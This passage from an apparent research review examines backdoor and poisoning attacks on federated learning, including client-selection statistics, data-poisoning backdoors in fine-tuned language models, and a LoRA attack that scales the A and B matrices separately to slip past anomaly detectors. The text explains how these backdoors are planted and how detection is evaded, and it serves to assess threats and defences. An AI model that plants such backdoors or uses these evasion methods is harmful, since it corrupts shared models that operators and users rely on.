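When malicious clients are rarely selected, untargeted attacks should be less effective than backdoors, because benign clients restore lost accuracy in the rounds without attackers but may leave a backdoor in place.

### Phones and institutions

Whether forced participation is realistic depends on who the clients are. Shejwalkar and colleagues distinguish large fleets of devices, where the server picks a small fraction each round, from groups of two to 100 institutions, such as banks or hospitals, that all take part in every round.

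The table compares several cases. The last two are illustrations.

| Setting | Clients | Selected per round | Malicious clients | Malicious updates per round | Rounds with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BackFed*, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 67% |
| *BackFed*, FEMNIST | 3,550 | 30 | 355 | 3 | 96% |
| 2018 Reddit attack | 83,293 | 100 | 8 | 0.01 | 1% |
| Phone fleet at the 0.01% limit | 1 billion | 5,000 | 100,000 | 0.5 | 39% |
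| Ten hospitals, one compromised | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The phone attacker takes part fairly often, but each of its updates is one of 5,000, so without scaling it has almost no effect. The compromised hospital has a tenth of the weight in every round. Its attack resembles the forced experiments and the video-surveillance study by Kaur and colleagues, in which one of four agencies was malicious and took part in every round.

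Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning by institutions unlikely, because contracts bind them and professionals maintain their software. This is a reasonable argument about how often such attacks would happen, but it doesn't make a successful one less harmful. DBA is also a poor fit here because it needs several compromised institutions, and an attacker with only one can use the complete trigger.

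The usual simulation with 100 clients represents neither case well. Even one malicious client makes up 1% of the total, which is 100 times the suggested limit for phones, and random selection doesn't match how institutions train. Among the well-known results, the 2018 Reddit attack comes closest to a realistic fleet of phones, because its share of malicious clients was almost exactly the suggested limit.

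### Fine-tuning language models

*BackFed* includes two small language models, one that predicts words in Reddit posts and one that classifies the sentiment of tweets. Model replacement kept attack success above 95% in both, during the attack and for 200 benign rounds afterwards. But the attacker again controlled 10% of the clients. For Reddit, this meant over 8,000 users and about ten malicious updates in each round of 100 clients, so random selection hardly limited the attack.

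Tests on large language models usually involve fine-tuning, in which clients adapt a model that has already learned from large amounts of text. *FedGraph* (2026), a paper on a defence, reports how a simple data-poisoning backdoor did under plain averaging:

| Compromised clients | Attack success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13.3% |
| 2 | 15.3% |
| 3 | 72.6% |

The jump between two and three malicious clients suggests that a small change in participation can determine whether the attack works. The paper's detection rates are consistent with ten clients per round, so the attackers probably made up 10%, 20% and 30% of each round. If so, the results apply to a constant number of malicious clients per round. Under random selection, an attacker with the same share of clients would submit three malicious updates in some rounds and fewer in many others.

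A backdoor attack may not need malicious clients. According to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), Zhao and colleagues (2026) spread poisoned examples, less than 10% of the training data in total, among benign clients, and attack success exceeded 85%. Defences that look for malicious clients did not detect the attack. Random selection would also offer little protection, because almost any group of clients would hold some of the poisoned examples. This is data poisoning, so the result is not evidence about attacks that scale or disguise model updates.

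Fine-tuning also changes what clients send. Many systems use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains two small matrices, A and B, whose product is the change to the model. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* that some systems receive A and B separately and never check the product. If A and B were single numbers, each limited to 2, an honest client might send 2 and 0.5, which multiply to 1, but an attacker could send 2 and 2, which multiply to 4.

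Dong and colleagues report that their attack evaded standard anomaly detectors on several language models. They describe harmful updates in general, so their result is evidence about the detectors, not about how well a triggered backdoor would work. If the server averages A and B separately, the scaling formula for model replacement does not apply directly, because the attacker's A also multiplies the other clients' B.

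The image-classifier percentages therefore don't apply to language models, though the broad pattern probably does, since more malicious updates also helped the attack in *FedGraph*'s test. None of these fine-tuning experiments isolates the effect of random selection or compares a split trigger with a complete one, so claims about DBA in large language models would be speculation.

### Real-world cases

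None of these studies documents a backdoor that an attacker planted in a deployed federated system. Chen and colleagues' study has "in the wild" in its title, but it simulates all its clients. The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that attacks are rare, because an operator might never notice a successful backdoor.
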